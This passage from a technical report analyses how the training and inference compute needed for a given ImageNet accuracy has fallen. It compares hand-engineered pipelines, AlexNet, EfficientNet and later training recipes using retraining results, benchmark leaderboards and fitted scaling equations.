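Hernandez and Brown also made a less thorough check at a higher target, ResNet-50's top-5 accuracy of 92.9 percent. EfficientNet-b1, a larger relative of EfficientNet-b0, took 71 epochs to reach it. They report a tenfold reduction in training compute over four years, with a halving time of 17 months. The closeness to the 16 months at AlexNet's level surprised them, because they had worried that the rate might depend heavily on the chosen accuracy. Statistical fits to published models, however, give halving times that vary widely with the target.

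The tenfold figure may be slightly too high. OpenAI lists the two requirements as 17 and 0.75 teraflop/s-days (one teraflop/s-day is 8.64 × 10¹⁶ FLOP), a ratio of 23, although the same table gives the reduction as 10. Over 71 epochs, 0.75 teraflop/s-days comes to 0.71 billion FLOP per image. If this included the backward pass, the forward pass would take only 0.24 billion, less than in the smaller EfficientNet-b0. The 0.75 therefore probably leaves out the backward pass. Tripling it to include that pass gives 2.25 teraflop/s-days, a 7.6-fold reduction. A halving time of 17 months also fits a sevenfold or eightfold reduction in four years better than a tenfold one, which would mean a halving every 14 months.

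### EfficientNet and the hand-engineered pipelines

The 44-fold gain leaves out AlexNet's own contribution, but the retraining results allow a comparison between the older pipelines and a network that reflects seven years of refinement by researchers. With multiplications and additions counted separately, EfficientNet-b0 took about 1.2 × 10¹⁶ FLOP to reach 79.1 percent accuracy. The AlexNet copy took 3.7 × 10¹⁷ FLOP over 62 epochs, slightly more than the usual estimate of AlexNet's compute would imply.

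| System | Top-5 accuracy | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Xerox, 2011 | 74.3% | 8 × 10¹⁵ to 3 × 10¹⁶ |
| Deep Fisher network, 2013 | 79.2% | 3.5 × 10¹⁶ to 1.7 × 10¹⁷ |
| AlexNet copy, stopped at 62 epochs | 78.8% | 3.7 × 10¹⁷ |
| EfficientNet-b0, 2019 | 79.1% | 1.2 × 10¹⁶ |

EfficientNet-b0 used about as much compute as the Xerox system and was nearly five percentage points more accurate. It used 3 to 14 times less compute than the deep Fisher network, which had probably used less than AlexNet. So AlexNet may well have raised the compute needed for about 79 percent accuracy, and later networks then reduced it to less than any known pipeline needed.

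Uncertain processor speeds and different test images are unlikely to explain a 3- to 14-fold gap. The more serious objection is that researchers mostly stopped improving pipelines after 2014. With equal effort, they might have made them more efficient too.

### Karpathy's rerun of a network from 1989

In 2022, Karpathy rebuilt the network that Yann LeCun and colleagues had trained in 1989 to read handwritten digits. It has 9,760 weights and was trained on 7,291 images of 16 × 16 pixels. Training took 23 passes through the data, or about 6 × 10¹⁰ FLOP at 64,000 multiply-adds per image. AlexNet's training took seven million times more. Hardware and software improvements made the same training procedure about 3,000 times faster, cutting it from three days on a workstation in the original run to 90 seconds on Karpathy's laptop.

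He then kept the network about the same size and changed its training one step at a time. The original data had probably been lost, so he used similar digits from a later collection. He counted mistakes on 2,007 test images.

| Training method (each row adds to the one above) | Passes | Test errors |
|---|---|---|
| Close to the 1989 method | 23 | 82 |
| Modern loss function for classification | 23 | 87 |
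| AdamW, which adapts the step size for each weight | 23 | 72 |
| Small random shifts of the images | 60 | 43 |
| Dropout and ReLUs | 80 | 32 |

The first two changes left the number of passes the same and removed only ten errors, which could be chance in a test of this size. Most of the improvement came with the last two, which required more than three times as many passes. Karpathy checked that running the old method for longer did not help much, so the new techniques made extra compute useful again. This is closer to changing how accuracy improves with compute than to reducing the compute needed to reach the old accuracy.

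More training data also reduced errors. With 50,000 training images and 100 passes, the 1989 method made 54 errors, and with the modern techniques added it made 24. The larger run of the 1989 method processed about 30 times as many images in total as the original run. The network is tiny and the task is easy, so the numbers don't apply to ImageNet. But the pattern resembles AlexNet's use of dropout, which also improved accuracy but required longer training.

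### Prices in the DAWNBench competition

Prices fell much faster than FLOP, as entries from Stanford DAWN's leaderboard for the competition show. The target was 93 percent top-5 accuracy.

| Date | Network | Hardware | Time | Price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2017 | ResNet-152 | 4 M60 GPUs | 13 days 11 hours | $2,323.39 |
| October 2017 | ResNet-152 | 8 K80 GPUs | 10 days 4 hours | $1,112.64 |
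| January 2018 | ResNet-50 | Amazon cloud machine | 14 hours 38 minutes | $358.22 |
| March 2018 | ResNet-50 | Google Cloud TPU | 12 hours 27 minutes | $82.07 |
| September 2018 | ResNet-50 | Google Cloud TPU | 2 hours 45 minutes | $12.60 |
| March 2020 | ResNet-50 | Alibaba cloud machine | 22 minutes | $7.43 |

The often-quoted 184-fold fall, from $2,323 to $12.60, took eleven months. The fall was 88-fold when measured from the organisers' other entry from the same starting month, which cost less than half as much. Both starting entries used ResNet-152, a much deeper network than the task required, so part of the saving came from switching to ResNet-50.

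Google's entries for ResNet-50 on its own chips, called TPUs, are easier to interpret. Between March and September 2018, the price of a training run fell by a factor of 6.5. Training time fell by a factor of 4.5, and the hourly rate implied by the table fell by a factor of 1.4, from $6.60 to $4.60. The leaderboard doesn't record how much of the time saving came from fewer operations and how much from keeping the chips busier.

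Even the price of a single run can be disputed, an ambiguity that a count of FLOP avoids. The teaching and research group fast.ai trained ResNet-50 in just under three hours in April 2018, and the leaderboard lists the price as $72.40. The group's own account, *Training Imagenet in 3 hours for USD 25* (2018), puts the actual cost at about a third of that and notes that the official results used a different figure.

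### Training records after 2019

OpenAI planned to keep tracking the compute needed to reach AlexNet's accuracy and invited others to submit new records, but its published table ends with EfficientNet-b0 in May 2019. Later competitions have mostly measured training time instead of compute, and have used a higher accuracy target. In MLPerf, an industry benchmark, the image task is to train a ResNet-50 to 75.9 percent top-1 accuracy, according to MLCommons' *MLPerf Training Benchmark Suite Results*. This is roughly the level of DAWNBench's target.

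In 2022 the company MosaicML published faster training recipes for ResNet-50. Its *Mosaic ResNet Deep Dive* describes one that reached 76.6 percent accuracy in 25.3 minutes on eight A100 GPUs, compared with 180 minutes for a standard recipe on the same machine. In 2024 Oracle trained a ResNet-50 for MLPerf in 13.3 minutes on eight H100 GPUs, the successor to the A100.

| Result | Hardware | Minutes | GPU-minutes |
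|---|---|---|---|
| MosaicML, 2022 | 8 A100s | 23.8 | 190 |
| Oracle, 2024 | 8 H100s | 13.3 | 107 |
| Oracle, 2024 | 64 H100s | 2.5 | 160 |

Oracle's larger system finished in a fifth of the time but used 50 percent more GPU time. The fastest MLPerf runs are even less informative about efficiency. In 2023, NVIDIA reported a record of 0.18 minutes, or 11 seconds, for the largest systems.

Some of the recent speedup comes from loading data faster rather than using fewer operations. In *FFCV*, Leclerc, Ilyas and colleagues (2023) timed a common ImageNet training program on eight A100s and found that the GPUs spent most of their time waiting for data. Reading all the training images took 75 seconds per epoch, which rose to 1,200 seconds when the program also decoded, cropped and flipped them. With instant data loading, training could have run about 30 times faster. Their faster loading software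 helped them train a ResNet-50 to 75 percent top-1 accuracy in under 20 minutes, half the time of the best earlier program.

They also used smaller images for most of the training, which does save arithmetic. The work in a convolutional layer grows with the number of pixels, so an image 160 pixels wide takes about half as many operations as one 224 pixels wide. MosaicML used both methods in its recipe and needed far fewer epochs than the usual 90.

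An original estimate suggests that this recipe still did not set a record for the fewest FLOP. Early versions reached about 76 percent accuracy after 30 epochs. By Hernandez and Brown's method, that comes to 4.4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP at full image size, or 2.2 × 10¹⁷ if smaller images halved the work. The corrected figure for EfficientNet-b1 in 2019 is lower, at 1.9 × 10¹⁷. ResNet-50 was probably faster in practice because its dense layers make better use of a GPU than EfficientNet's sparser ones.

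The recipes also show roughly how compute rises with accuracy for ResNet-50. MosaicML reached 76.6 percent in 25 minutes, 78.1 percent in 52, 79.9 percent in 255 and 81.0 percent in 880. Going from the lowest of these accuracies to the highest, a gain of 4.4 points, took 35 times as long. No single recipe was best at every training length. Strong random changes to the training images slowed training and did not help short runs enough to justify using them, but they were needed to pass 80 percent. In more than 500 runs without them, accuracy never exceeded 79.87 percent, however long the training lasted.

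Better training algorithms have brought smaller gains when researchers hold everything else constant. In the AlgoPerf competition, entrants could change the training algorithm but not the network, the hardware or the target accuracy. *Accelerating Neural Network Training* (Kasimbeg, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) reports that the winner trained networks about 28 percent faster on average than a well-tuned baseline across eight tasks. On a vision transformer, it took less than half the baseline's time. On ResNet-50, only one entry reached the target reliably, and it used 97 percent of the time allowed, while the winner and the baseline reached the target in some attempts and fell just short in others. Kasimbeg and colleagues think the target may have been harder for ResNet-50 because researchers had studied that network so thoroughly.

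Another approach is to begin training with easier material. *EfficientTrain++* (2024) reports training DeiT-Small, a small vision transformer, about 1.5 times as fast on ImageNet while raising its top-1 accuracy from 80.3 to 81.0 percent. The speedup again excludes the search for the right training sequence, which took 426 GPU-hours.

*94% on CIFAR-10 in 3.29 Seconds on a Single GPU* (2024) provides the clearest recent FLOP count. It describes a method that reaches 94 percent accuracy on CIFAR-10, a benchmark of very small images, with 26 times fewer FLOP than the best system of 2011, a neural network that reached 80.5 percent. The compute-equivalent gain is therefore at least 26, and probably much more, because the older network would have needed extra compute to reach 94 percent, if it could have done so at all.

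On ImageNet, the time and money needed to reach a fixed accuracy kept falling after 2019, and the best single-machine times were still improving in 2024. The evidence that the FLOP needed also kept falling is weaker. EfficientTrain++ and AlgoPerf suggest further savings from better training, but they measured time at other accuracies, so they don't show whether the 44-fold reduction continued at the same rate.

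## Statistical estimates from published models

Retraining gives precise results for a few networks at one or two accuracies. Researchers can instead collect the published results of many networks and fit an equation that relates accuracy to compute, training data and date. This method covers a wide range of accuracies without any new training runs. But published networks differ in compute, training data and date all at once, so the estimates depend heavily on the form of the equation.

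### Erdil and Besiroglu's equation

Erdil and Besiroglu fitted an equation to 124 networks tested on ImageNet, using each network's top-1 accuracy, year, number of training images and estimated training compute. They took at most three networks from any one paper and left out those designed by architecture search, which probably respond differently to extra compute. With their estimates filled in, the equation is

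accuracy = σ(C) × σ(D)

C = 0.889 + 0.159 × (year − 2012) + 0.154 × ln(compute / (4.7 × 10¹⁷))

D = 1.783 + 0.019 × (year − 2012) + 0.063 × ln(images / 1.28 million)

The logistic function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. C stands for effective compute and D for effective data, both on a logarithmic scale. Each includes a term that grows every year to represent better algorithms.

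The equation measures compute and images relative to AlexNet's, so both logarithms are zero for AlexNet. AlexNet's predicted accuracy is therefore σ(0.889) × σ(1.783) = 0.709 × 0.856, or 60.7 percent. A single AlexNet scored 59.3 percent on the 2012 validation images. The latest version of the paper still lists AlexNet's 36.7 percent error rate as an accuracy.

Because the equation multiplies two numbers below 1, accuracy can't exceed either of them. With ImageNet's 1.28 million images, the data term was 0.856 in 2012, so no amount of compute would have taken that year's methods past 85.6 percent. More images, or better use of them, would raise this limit.

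The halving time follows from two of the coefficients. Doubling the compute adds 0.154 × ln 2, or 0.107, to C. A year of better algorithms adds 0.159, which is worth 1.49 doublings. Therefore

halving time = 12 months × ln 2 × 0.154 / 0.159 = 8.1 months

Erdil and Besiroglu report a slightly longer time, 8.95 months, with a 95 percent interval of 3.55 to 25.40 months. They obtained these figures by bootstrapping, which means refitting the equation to many random resamples of the networks. The 8.95 months is the average of the results, and the interval comes from their spread.

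Over the seven years from AlexNet to EfficientNet, a halving time of 8.95 months implies a 670-fold reduction in compute, while the ends of that interval imply reductions of 10-fold and 13-million-fold. The 44-fold reduction that Hernandez and Brown measured falls within this range but is about a fifteenth of the central estimate.

Erdil and Besiroglu offer two reasons for the difference, but neither accounts for much of it. The first is that AlexNet's accuracy is an easy target, which makes progress look slower. Their own halving time for a target of 60 percent is 7.7 months, however, so an easy target can't explain a measured 16 months. The second is that old networks retrained today benefit from newer software libraries. These libraries mostly make the same operations run faster, which should have little effect on a count of FLOP.

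### Halving times at different accuracies

The table compares Erdil and Besiroglu's halving times for different target accuracies with new estimates calculated from the published coefficients. The new estimates are averages over 2012 to 2022 and assume 1.28 million training images. The last two columns show the compute the equation implies for each target, as a multiple of AlexNet's.

| Top-1 target | Published halving time (months) | Recalculated (months) | Compute with 2012 methods | Compute with 2022 methods |
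|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 7.72 | 7.7 | 0.8 | 0.000015 |
| 70% | 7.46 | 7.4 | 53 | 0.0007 |
| 80% | 6.71 | 6.7 | 97,000 | 0.4 |
| 84% | 5.35 | 5.2 | 450 million | 56 |
| 88% | 0.67 | Undefined | No amount | No amount |

The halving time barely changes for accuracy targets between 60 and 80 percent, then falls steeply for higher targets. It falls because the data term sets a ceiling on accuracy, which rises from 85.6 percent in 2012 to 87.8 percent in 2022. Targets just below the ceiling require enormous compute, and raising the ceiling slightly cuts that requirement by a huge factor. With these coefficients, 88 percent still cannot be reached in 2022. The published halving time of 0.67 months is about what the equation gives in 2023, shortly after the ceiling passes 88 percent.

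The tenfold range in halving times is much less certain than it looks, because it comes entirely from the coefficient for yearly improvement in the use of data. That coefficient is estimated at 0.019, but its interval runs from −0.036 to 0.089, so it may well be zero. If it were, the halving time would be 8.1 months at every accuracy below the ceiling. The data therefore give little information about how fast the halving time changes as the target accuracy rises.

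### Dividing the credit between algorithms, compute and data

A later network usually has better algorithms and more compute than an earlier one, and how much each contributed depends on the order in which one adds them. Suppose a network from 2016 used ten times AlexNet's compute and the same images. The equation gives these accuracies:

| Algorithms | AlexNet's compute | Ten times as much |
|---|---|---|
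| 2012 | 60.7% | 66.4% |
| 2016 | 71.1% | 75.1% |

Compute adds 5.8 of the 14.4 points if it comes first and 4.0 if it comes after the algorithms, which add the remaining 8.6 or 10.4. Shapley attribution, a game theory method for dividing a joint gain, averages each factor's contribution over all possible orders. It attributes 9.5 points, or 66 percent, to algorithms and 34 percent to compute. With data as a third factor, there are six orders to average over.

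Erdil and Besiroglu applied this method to pairs of well-known networks. BiT-L and ViT-e are later networks trained on much larger collections of images.

| From | To | Algorithms | Compute | Data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | ResNet-50 | 65% | 35% | None |
| AlexNet | ResNeXt-101 | 71% | 29% | None |
| AlexNet | BiT-L | 41% | 47% | 12% |
| AlexNet | ViT-e | 42% | 44% | 15% |
| ResNet-50 | BiT-L | 31% | 47% | 22% |
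| ResNeXt-101 | BiT-L | 25% | 50% | 25% |

Epoch AI attributes about 45 percent of progress since AlexNet to algorithms, 45 percent to compute and 10 percent to data. The algorithms' share was larger in the early years, when networks improved quickly on a fixed set of images. Most of that share came from yearly gains in the use of compute. From AlexNet to ResNet-50, for example, better use of compute accounts for 60 percent of the improvement and better use of data for 5 percent.

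Calculating these shares requires accuracies for combinations that mostly never existed, such as 2012 methods with BiT-L's compute. The equation estimates those accuracies, so any error in it carries over to the shares. Repeating the attribution with the log-odds of accuracy, ln(p/(1 − p)), changed the results very little, but this tests only the choice of scale.

The published table also appears to contain a mistake. It gives the reduction in error from AlexNet to ResNet-50 as 23.7 points, but its figures for AlexNet to BiT-L (24.2 points) and ResNet-50 to BiT-L (10.4 points) imply a reduction of only 13.8 points.

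### Weaknesses of the fit

The equation reproduces accuracy well but compute much less well. Its typical error near 80 percent accuracy is about 2 points, but according to the same equation, going from 78 to 80 percent with 2022 methods takes about five times as much compute.

The coefficients are also unstable. Erdil and Besiroglu found that very different sets of coefficients sometimes fitted the data almost equally well, and in 2 to 5 percent of resamples the program returned one of these other sets. The estimates are therefore heavily skewed, and ordinary standard errors measure their uncertainty poorly. The researchers had to add a mild penalty on large coefficients to keep the coefficients for data realistic.

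They also assumed that algorithms improve at the same rate every year, because most of their networks are from the later years and there were too few early ones to estimate a separate rate for each year. They warn readers not to conclude that progress was steady. In the retraining experiments, it came in bursts.

The dataset starts with AlexNet and contains no hand-engineered pipelines, which is the most serious limitation for studying the 2012 transition. The yearly term describes how neural networks improved after they had replaced earlier methods. Extrapolating it back to 2011 would assume that the change from Fisher vectors to neural networks brought exactly one ordinary year of progress.

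A more cautious use of the equation is to apply it only to 2012 and estimate how much compute a network would have needed to match the Xerox pipeline's top-1 accuracy of 54.3 percent. In this original calculation, the compute term must equal 0.543 / 0.856, or 0.634, which requires C = 0.55 instead of AlexNet's 0.889. This lowers the compute from AlexNet's by a factor of e^(0.338/0.154), or 9, to 5 × 10¹⁶ FLOP. The Xerox system used an estimated 8 × 10¹⁵ to 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP, so the compute-equivalent gain at this accuracy would be 0.15 to 0.6, meaning the network would have needed more compute than the Xerox system.

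But the Xerox result is for the 2010 test images, on which AlexNet scored 3.2 points higher than on the 2012 images. Subtracting 3.2 points from the Xerox accuracy changes the gain to between 0.4 and 1.6. The equation therefore does not clearly show that networks saved or wasted compute at the accuracies pipelines had already reached.

### How compute grows as error falls

Erdil and Besiroglu built on a dataset from *The Computational Limits of Deep Learning* (Thompson, Greenewald and colleagues, 2020), which addresses the simpler question of how much more compute networks use when their error is lower. Thompson and colleagues plotted the logarithm of the error against the logarithm of the compute for 62 ImageNet networks and found a slope of −0.11. Compute therefore grows as roughly the ninth power of 1/error, so halving the error takes about 2⁹, or 512, times as much compute. The 95 percent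 interval for the power is 7 to 13.9, which gives a factor between 128 and about 15,000.

The compute in this result is the number of operations in one pass through the network, which is close to inference compute. For the 43 networks with enough information, Thompson and colleagues also estimated training compute from the hardware and training time, a less precise method. With those estimates the power was about 14, so halving the error takes 16,000 times as much compute.

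Thompson and colleagues compare these results with a theoretical best case. If a network needs more weights than training images, the number of weights has to grow in proportion to the number of images, n. Training compute is proportional to the number of weights times the number of images, so it grows as n². In statistical theory, error falls at best as 1/√n, so halving it takes at least four times as many images and 16 times as much compute. Compute therefore grows as the fourth power of 1/error in the best case, far less steeply than in the data. The argument applies to a particular kind of prediction error, and they extend it to classification by analogy.

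Forecasts for distant targets depend heavily on which equation is fitted to the past data. Cutting the error from 11.5 percent, the best at the time, to 5 percent would take 10⁵ times as much compute under the power law, but 10¹³ times as much under an exponential equation that fits the past results about equally well. Estimates of how much compute 2012 methods would need to reach modern accuracies are equally unreliable, because they also extend a curve far beyond the networks it was fitted to.

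The relation also combines networks from different years, so it does not show how accuracy changes with compute for any one method. When Thompson and colleagues added a yearly trend, they found that three years of better algorithms had the same effect as a tenfold increase in compute. At that rate, the compute needed for a given accuracy halves every 36 / log₂(10), or 10.8, months, close to Erdil and Besiroglu's estimate of nine months. The agreement is only modest confirmation, since the two groups share much of their data.

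### Constant gains and steeper curves

An improvement can change a compute-accuracy curve in two ways. Suppose the old method's error, not counting any part that no method can remove, is

E = A × C^(−a)

where C is now the training compute itself. A constant gain of g makes every FLOP worth g of the old ones, so the new error is A × (gC)^(−a). On logarithmic axes the new curve is parallel to the old one, and one number describes the improvement at every scale. A steeper curve has a larger exponent, b, so that its error falls faster as compute grows. If the two curves cross at compute C₀, the gain is

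f(C) = (C / C₀)^(1 − a/b)

When the exponents are 0.10 and 0.125 and the curves cross at 10¹⁶ FLOP, the gain is 2.5 at 10¹⁸ FLOP and 16 at 10²² FLOP. At 10¹⁴ FLOP the gain is 0.4, which means the new method is worse. A constant gain above 1 supports the downward hypothesis, while a change in the exponent supports the different-curve hypothesis.

Erdil and Besiroglu's equation can't distinguish between these because it uses the same coefficient, 0.154, to link compute to accuracy in every year. All progress in the use of compute therefore has to appear as a constant gain.

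Thompson and colleagues illustrate a more extreme change of curve with a simulation. The task was to predict a quantity that depended on 10 of 1,000 possible factors. An "expert" program used 10 factors chosen in advance, of which 9 were right. A flexible program could use any of the 1,000, with a penalty that favored using only a few. The expert program needed much less computation and was more accurate with little data, but its accuracy leveled off because it left out one relevant factor. With enough data, the flexible program was more accurate.

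This simulation resembles the comparison between hand-engineered features and trained networks, and it shows why the curve for hand-engineered features might flatten while the curve for networks keeps improving. But it only simulates linear regression, and it assumes that the expert misses some relevant variables. The Fisher vector pipeline was less rigid than the simulated expert, because researchers could add colour, regions and more Gaussians.

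### Evidence from language models

The gap that Gundlach and colleagues found between LSTMs and transformers widens because their exponents differ. The 2026 revision of their paper gives exponents of 0.067 for the LSTM and 0.093 for a modern transformer, so each tenfold increase in the LSTM's compute makes the transformer's advantage about 1.9 times larger. A transformer without most post-2017 refinements has an exponent of 0.089, almost the same as the modern one's.

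They then extended the curves to the compute of leading models in 2023, about 1.3 × 10²² FLOP. They estimate that all the improvements since the LSTM give a 3,360-fold gain at that scale, but might give only about a 20-fold gain at 10¹⁶ FLOP. On a logarithmic scale, the switch to transformers and a better rule for dividing compute between a model's size and its training data account for 88 percent of the larger gain.

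Developers used more compute every year. If an algorithmic invention helps more with more compute, each year's models would have benefited more from the same invention, even if no one had invented anything new. A statistical fit with a yearly term would count this growing benefit as steady algorithmic progress rather than an effect of increased compute.

The measured rate also depends on the older method chosen for comparison. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of increasingly large transformers that all use mixture of experts, a design that activates only part of the network for each input. The compute-equivalent gain of these models grows by about 63 percent a year when measured against LSTMs, but stays constant at 2 when measured against ordinary transformers.

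The extrapolation covers about five orders of magnitude and is very sensitive to the exponents. Even with the curves held fixed at 10¹⁶ FLOP, the total gain would be 485 instead of 3,360 if the difference between the exponents were 25 percent smaller, and 35,860 if it were 25 percent larger. The LSTMs might also have scaled better with more tuning. The experiments are good evidence that the gap widened over the range tested, but much weaker evidence for its size in 2023.

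Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, face the same problem with published results. They combine scores from 38 benchmarks into one capability score for each language model and assume that

capability = k × ln(training compute) + b

where b rises as algorithms improve. To estimate k, they compare models of different sizes within one family, which share the same algorithms and data. This avoids having to separate the effects of compute and date, which usually rise together. With an average k of 0.168 and a yearly rise in b of 0.297, the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year. Across the three families, the estimates range from 1 to 50.

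The equation uses the same k for all models, so the yearly gain is the same at every scale. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that better algorithms could change k, in which case compute requirements might fall faster at 10²⁵ FLOP than at 10²¹. They assumed a constant k because they didn't have enough data to test whether it changes.

### What carries over to image recognition

A rate of progress for image recognition means little without a reference method and an accuracy. EfficientNet-b0's gain is 44-fold over AlexNet, but it could be infinite over a Fisher vector pipeline that had reached a plateau, at the same accuracy, and close to 1 over another efficient network from 2019.

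The exponents from the language experiments don't apply to image recognition, because researchers measure error differently in text prediction and because both language architectures were neural networks trained end to end. The step from pipelines to AlexNet was a bigger change of method, so a change of slope is at least as plausible there, but the language experiments can't show that it happened.

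Some evidence from images also suggests that the slope does not change among networks. *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* (2017) reports experiments in four areas, including image processing, in which better designs lowered the error but did not appear to change the exponent. That exponent relates error to the amount of training data instead of compute, and all the designs were neural networks.

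Another original calculation, comparing Erdil and Besiroglu's equation with the retraining results, suggests the opposite. A reimplemented AlexNet with 79.1 percent top-5 accuracy has a top-1 accuracy of 56.5 percent. For that top-1 accuracy in 2019, the equation gives about 6 × 10¹³ FLOP. In Hernandez and Brown's experiments, EfficientNet-b0 needed about 1.2 × 10¹⁶ FLOP, or 200 times as much.

Gains that grow with compute would produce this pattern, because the equation applies a rate of progress estimated from large, accurate networks to small training runs. Other possible explanations are that researchers put little effort into minimising compute at such a low accuracy, or that the coefficients are wrong. Training AlexNet and several later designs at many levels of compute, with equally careful tuning, would show whether the gains grow with compute.

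## Measurements of the cost of classifying one image

Developers train a system once, but it runs inference every time it classifies an image. *Compute and Energy Consumption Trends in Deep Learning Inference* (Desislavov, Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo, 2021) cites an estimate that inference accounts for up to 90 percent of the cost of deployed systems. A system that takes more compute to train can take less to run. AlexNet took far more compute to train than the Xerox pipeline of 2011, but it probably took less to classify an image.

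### AlexNet and the contest pipelines

Lin and colleagues reported 2 to 15 core-seconds per photograph for each of the NEC-UIUC system's six feature sets. Classifying a photograph therefore took 12 to 90 core-seconds, plus the time to compute the scores.

AlexNet's forward pass takes 1.42 billion FLOP (GFLOP). At 1 to 5 GFLOP/s, the speed assumed earlier for the pipelines, the same core would run it in 0.3 to 1.4 seconds. This is an original estimate, not a timing, but AlexNet would be at least eight times faster even at the slowest assumed speed.

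Timings on slightly later machines suggest that the true figure is near the fast end. Donahue, Jia and colleagues (2013), in *DeCAF*, ran their copy of AlexNet on an 8-core machine at about 40 images per second, or 0.2 core-seconds per image, which implies about 7 GFLOP/s per core. *Convolutional Neural Network-based Place Recognition* (2014) reports 10 images per second on a standard CPU for a network from the Caffe software library. Jia, Shelhamer and colleagues (2014), in *Caffe*, report that the library took about 2.5 milliseconds per image on a GPU.

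Some of the pipelines' operations can be counted without assuming a processor speed. The NEC-UIUC system multiplied 1.18 million features by a weight for each of 1,000 labels, which took 2.4 GFLOP, more than the whole of AlexNet. This last step would have taken 1.5 GFLOP even if the program had entirely skipped the three feature sets with many zeros. In the Xerox system, comparing patches with Gaussians took 2.6 GFLOP for each of the system's two halves, and computing the final scores took another 2.1 GFLOP.

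The table combines these counts with the estimates from running times. Accuracies are for the 2010 test images.

| System | Top-5 accuracy | Training compute (FLOP) | Inference compute (GFLOP per image) |
|---|---|---|---|
| NEC-UIUC, 2010 | 71.8% | 5 × 10¹⁶ to 6 × 10¹⁷ | 14 to 450 |
| Xerox, 2011 | 74.3% | 8 × 10¹⁵ to 3 × 10¹⁶ | 7 to 25 |
| AlexNet, one patch per image | 81.7% | 4.7 × 10¹⁷ | 1.4 |
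| AlexNet, ten patches per image | 83.0% | 4.7 × 10¹⁷ | 14 |

AlexNet took much more compute to train than the Xerox system, but 5 to 18 times less to classify an image from a single patch. Krizhevsky and colleagues averaged predictions over ten patches for their main results, which raised accuracy by 1.3 points but removed most or all of this advantage.

Chatfield and colleagues compared the two kinds of feature more directly by timing both on a single core. With ten variants of each image, their best Fisher vectors took about 120 seconds per image and a medium-sized network took about 2.4 seconds. With one variant, the medium-sized network took 0.3 seconds and a smaller one, similar to AlexNet, took 0.13 seconds.

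These Fisher vectors, however, required unusually heavy computation because the program first doubled the width and height of the image and then took a patch every 3 pixels at seven scales. A photograph of 500 by 375 pixels produced about 83,000 patches at the finest scale alone, compared with about 10,000 per image in the Xerox system. The 50-fold gap therefore applies to a pipeline tuned for accuracy, and a faster version would have narrowed it.

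### Why training and running costs diverged

For a network, with the usual factor of 3 for the backward pass,

training compute / (number of training images × inference compute) = 3 × number of epochs

This ratio was 270 for AlexNet, which trained for 90 epochs. It was about 1 to 3 for the NEC-UIUC pipeline and about 1 for the Xerox pipeline, both of which extracted each image's features only once. If a network and a pipeline used the same amount of compute for training, the network would therefore need about a hundredth as much compute as the pipeline, or less, to classify an image.

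Which system used less compute overall depends on how many images people classify. Training AlexNet took about 4.5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP more than training the Xerox system, but AlexNet then used 6 to 24 GFLOP less per image. By this estimate, AlexNet's total compute fell below the Xerox system's after 20 to 80 million images. Jia and colleagues report that one GPU running Caffe could process over 40 million images a day, so a large photo service could have reached that point within two days. A research group with 100,000 test images would have stayed far below it.

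FLOP counts are only a rough guide to running time. When Donahue and colleagues ran their network on a single image, the fully connected layers took the most time, although they perform only 8 percent of AlexNet's arithmetic. These layers hold 58.6 million weights, or 234 megabytes at 4 bytes each, and for a single image the processor has to fetch every weight to use it once. The group reached 40 images per second by processing many images together, so that each fetched weight was used for more than one image.

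### HOG and network features on dedicated chips

Many devices use much simpler hand-engineered features than the contest pipelines did. *Towards Closing the Energy Gap Between HOG and CNN Features* (Suleiman, Chen and colleagues, 2017) compared two chips, one built for object detection and the other for running neural networks. Detection means locating objects in an image as well as naming them.

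The first chip computes HOG features. It divides the image into cells of 8 by 8 pixels, builds a nine-bin histogram of the directions of brightness changes in each cell, and adjusts each histogram for the brightness of its surroundings. It repeats this on copies of the image at several sizes. The second chip, Eyeriss, can run many different convolutional networks. Suleiman and colleagues used it to run the convolutional layers of AlexNet and the larger VGG-16. Both chips use 65-nanometre manufacturing technology and have similar numbers of logic gates and amounts of memory.

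| Measurement | HOG | AlexNet features | VGG-16 features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operations per pixel | 700 | 25,800 | 610,300 |
| Energy per pixel (nanojoules) | 0.5 | 155.5 | 6,742.9 |
| External memory traffic (bytes per pixel) | 1.0 | 74.7 | 2,128.6 |
| Speed (million pixels per second) | 62.5 | 1.8 | 0.04 |

Computing AlexNet's features took 311 times as much energy per pixel as computing HOG features, and VGG-16's took 13,486 times as much. For a 224-by-224-pixel image, that is about 0.025 millijoules for HOG, 8 millijoules for AlexNet and 340 millijoules for VGG-16. Suleiman and colleagues suggest that a processor built into a camera should use less than 1 nanojoule per pixel, about what video compression uses, a limit that HOG met and both networks far exceeded.

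AlexNet's five convolutional layers used a measured 311 times as much energy as HOG and nearly doubled its mean average precision on PASCAL VOC 2007. The first three layers were enough to match HOG's accuracy, but at about 100 times its energy. Using all five layers took only 22 percent more energy than using three, which would put three layers at about 255 times HOG's energy, so the 100 is probably a round figure.

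The energy gap exists mainly because AlexNet performs 37 times as many operations per pixel as HOG, and Eyeriss used about 10 times as much energy per operation because it has to be programmable. HOG's filters are fixed, so engineers can build them into the circuit. The filter that measures brightness changes consists of the numbers −1, 0 and 1, which require no multiplication. Eyeriss has to fetch its weights from memory and handle layers of many shapes. Engineers could not feasibly build AlexNet's weights into a chip of the same size, because the chip would have had room for about 10,000 fixed multipliers and the convolutional layers have 2.3 million weights.

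Suleiman and colleagues list several ways to save energy. Lower numerical precision had reduced energy 2.6-fold in one design, and removing unneeded weights had reduced it 3.7-fold in another. They estimate that combining methods could reduce energy about 10-fold. AlexNet's features would then still take about 30 times as much energy as HOG, down from 311 times.

### Simple features and elaborate pipelines

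The chip measurements are consistent with the finding that AlexNet took less compute to run than the contest pipelines, because HOG was only the first step in the NEC-UIUC system. At 700 operations per pixel, HOG takes at most 0.2 billion operations on a 500 by 500 pixel image, while the full system took at least 14 GFLOP. Lin and colleagues extracted overlapping patches at three sizes, which takes more compute than the chip's version of HOG, but most of the compute probably went into coding the patches with large codebooks and scoring the result.

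Networks therefore take less compute to run than pipelines designed to win contests, but much more than the simple features used in small devices. This fits the different-curve hypothesis for inference compute, with networks needing more compute at low accuracy and less at high accuracy. But the evidence that the curves cross is indirect, because the HOG results are for detection on 20 labels and the pipeline results are for classification on 1,000.

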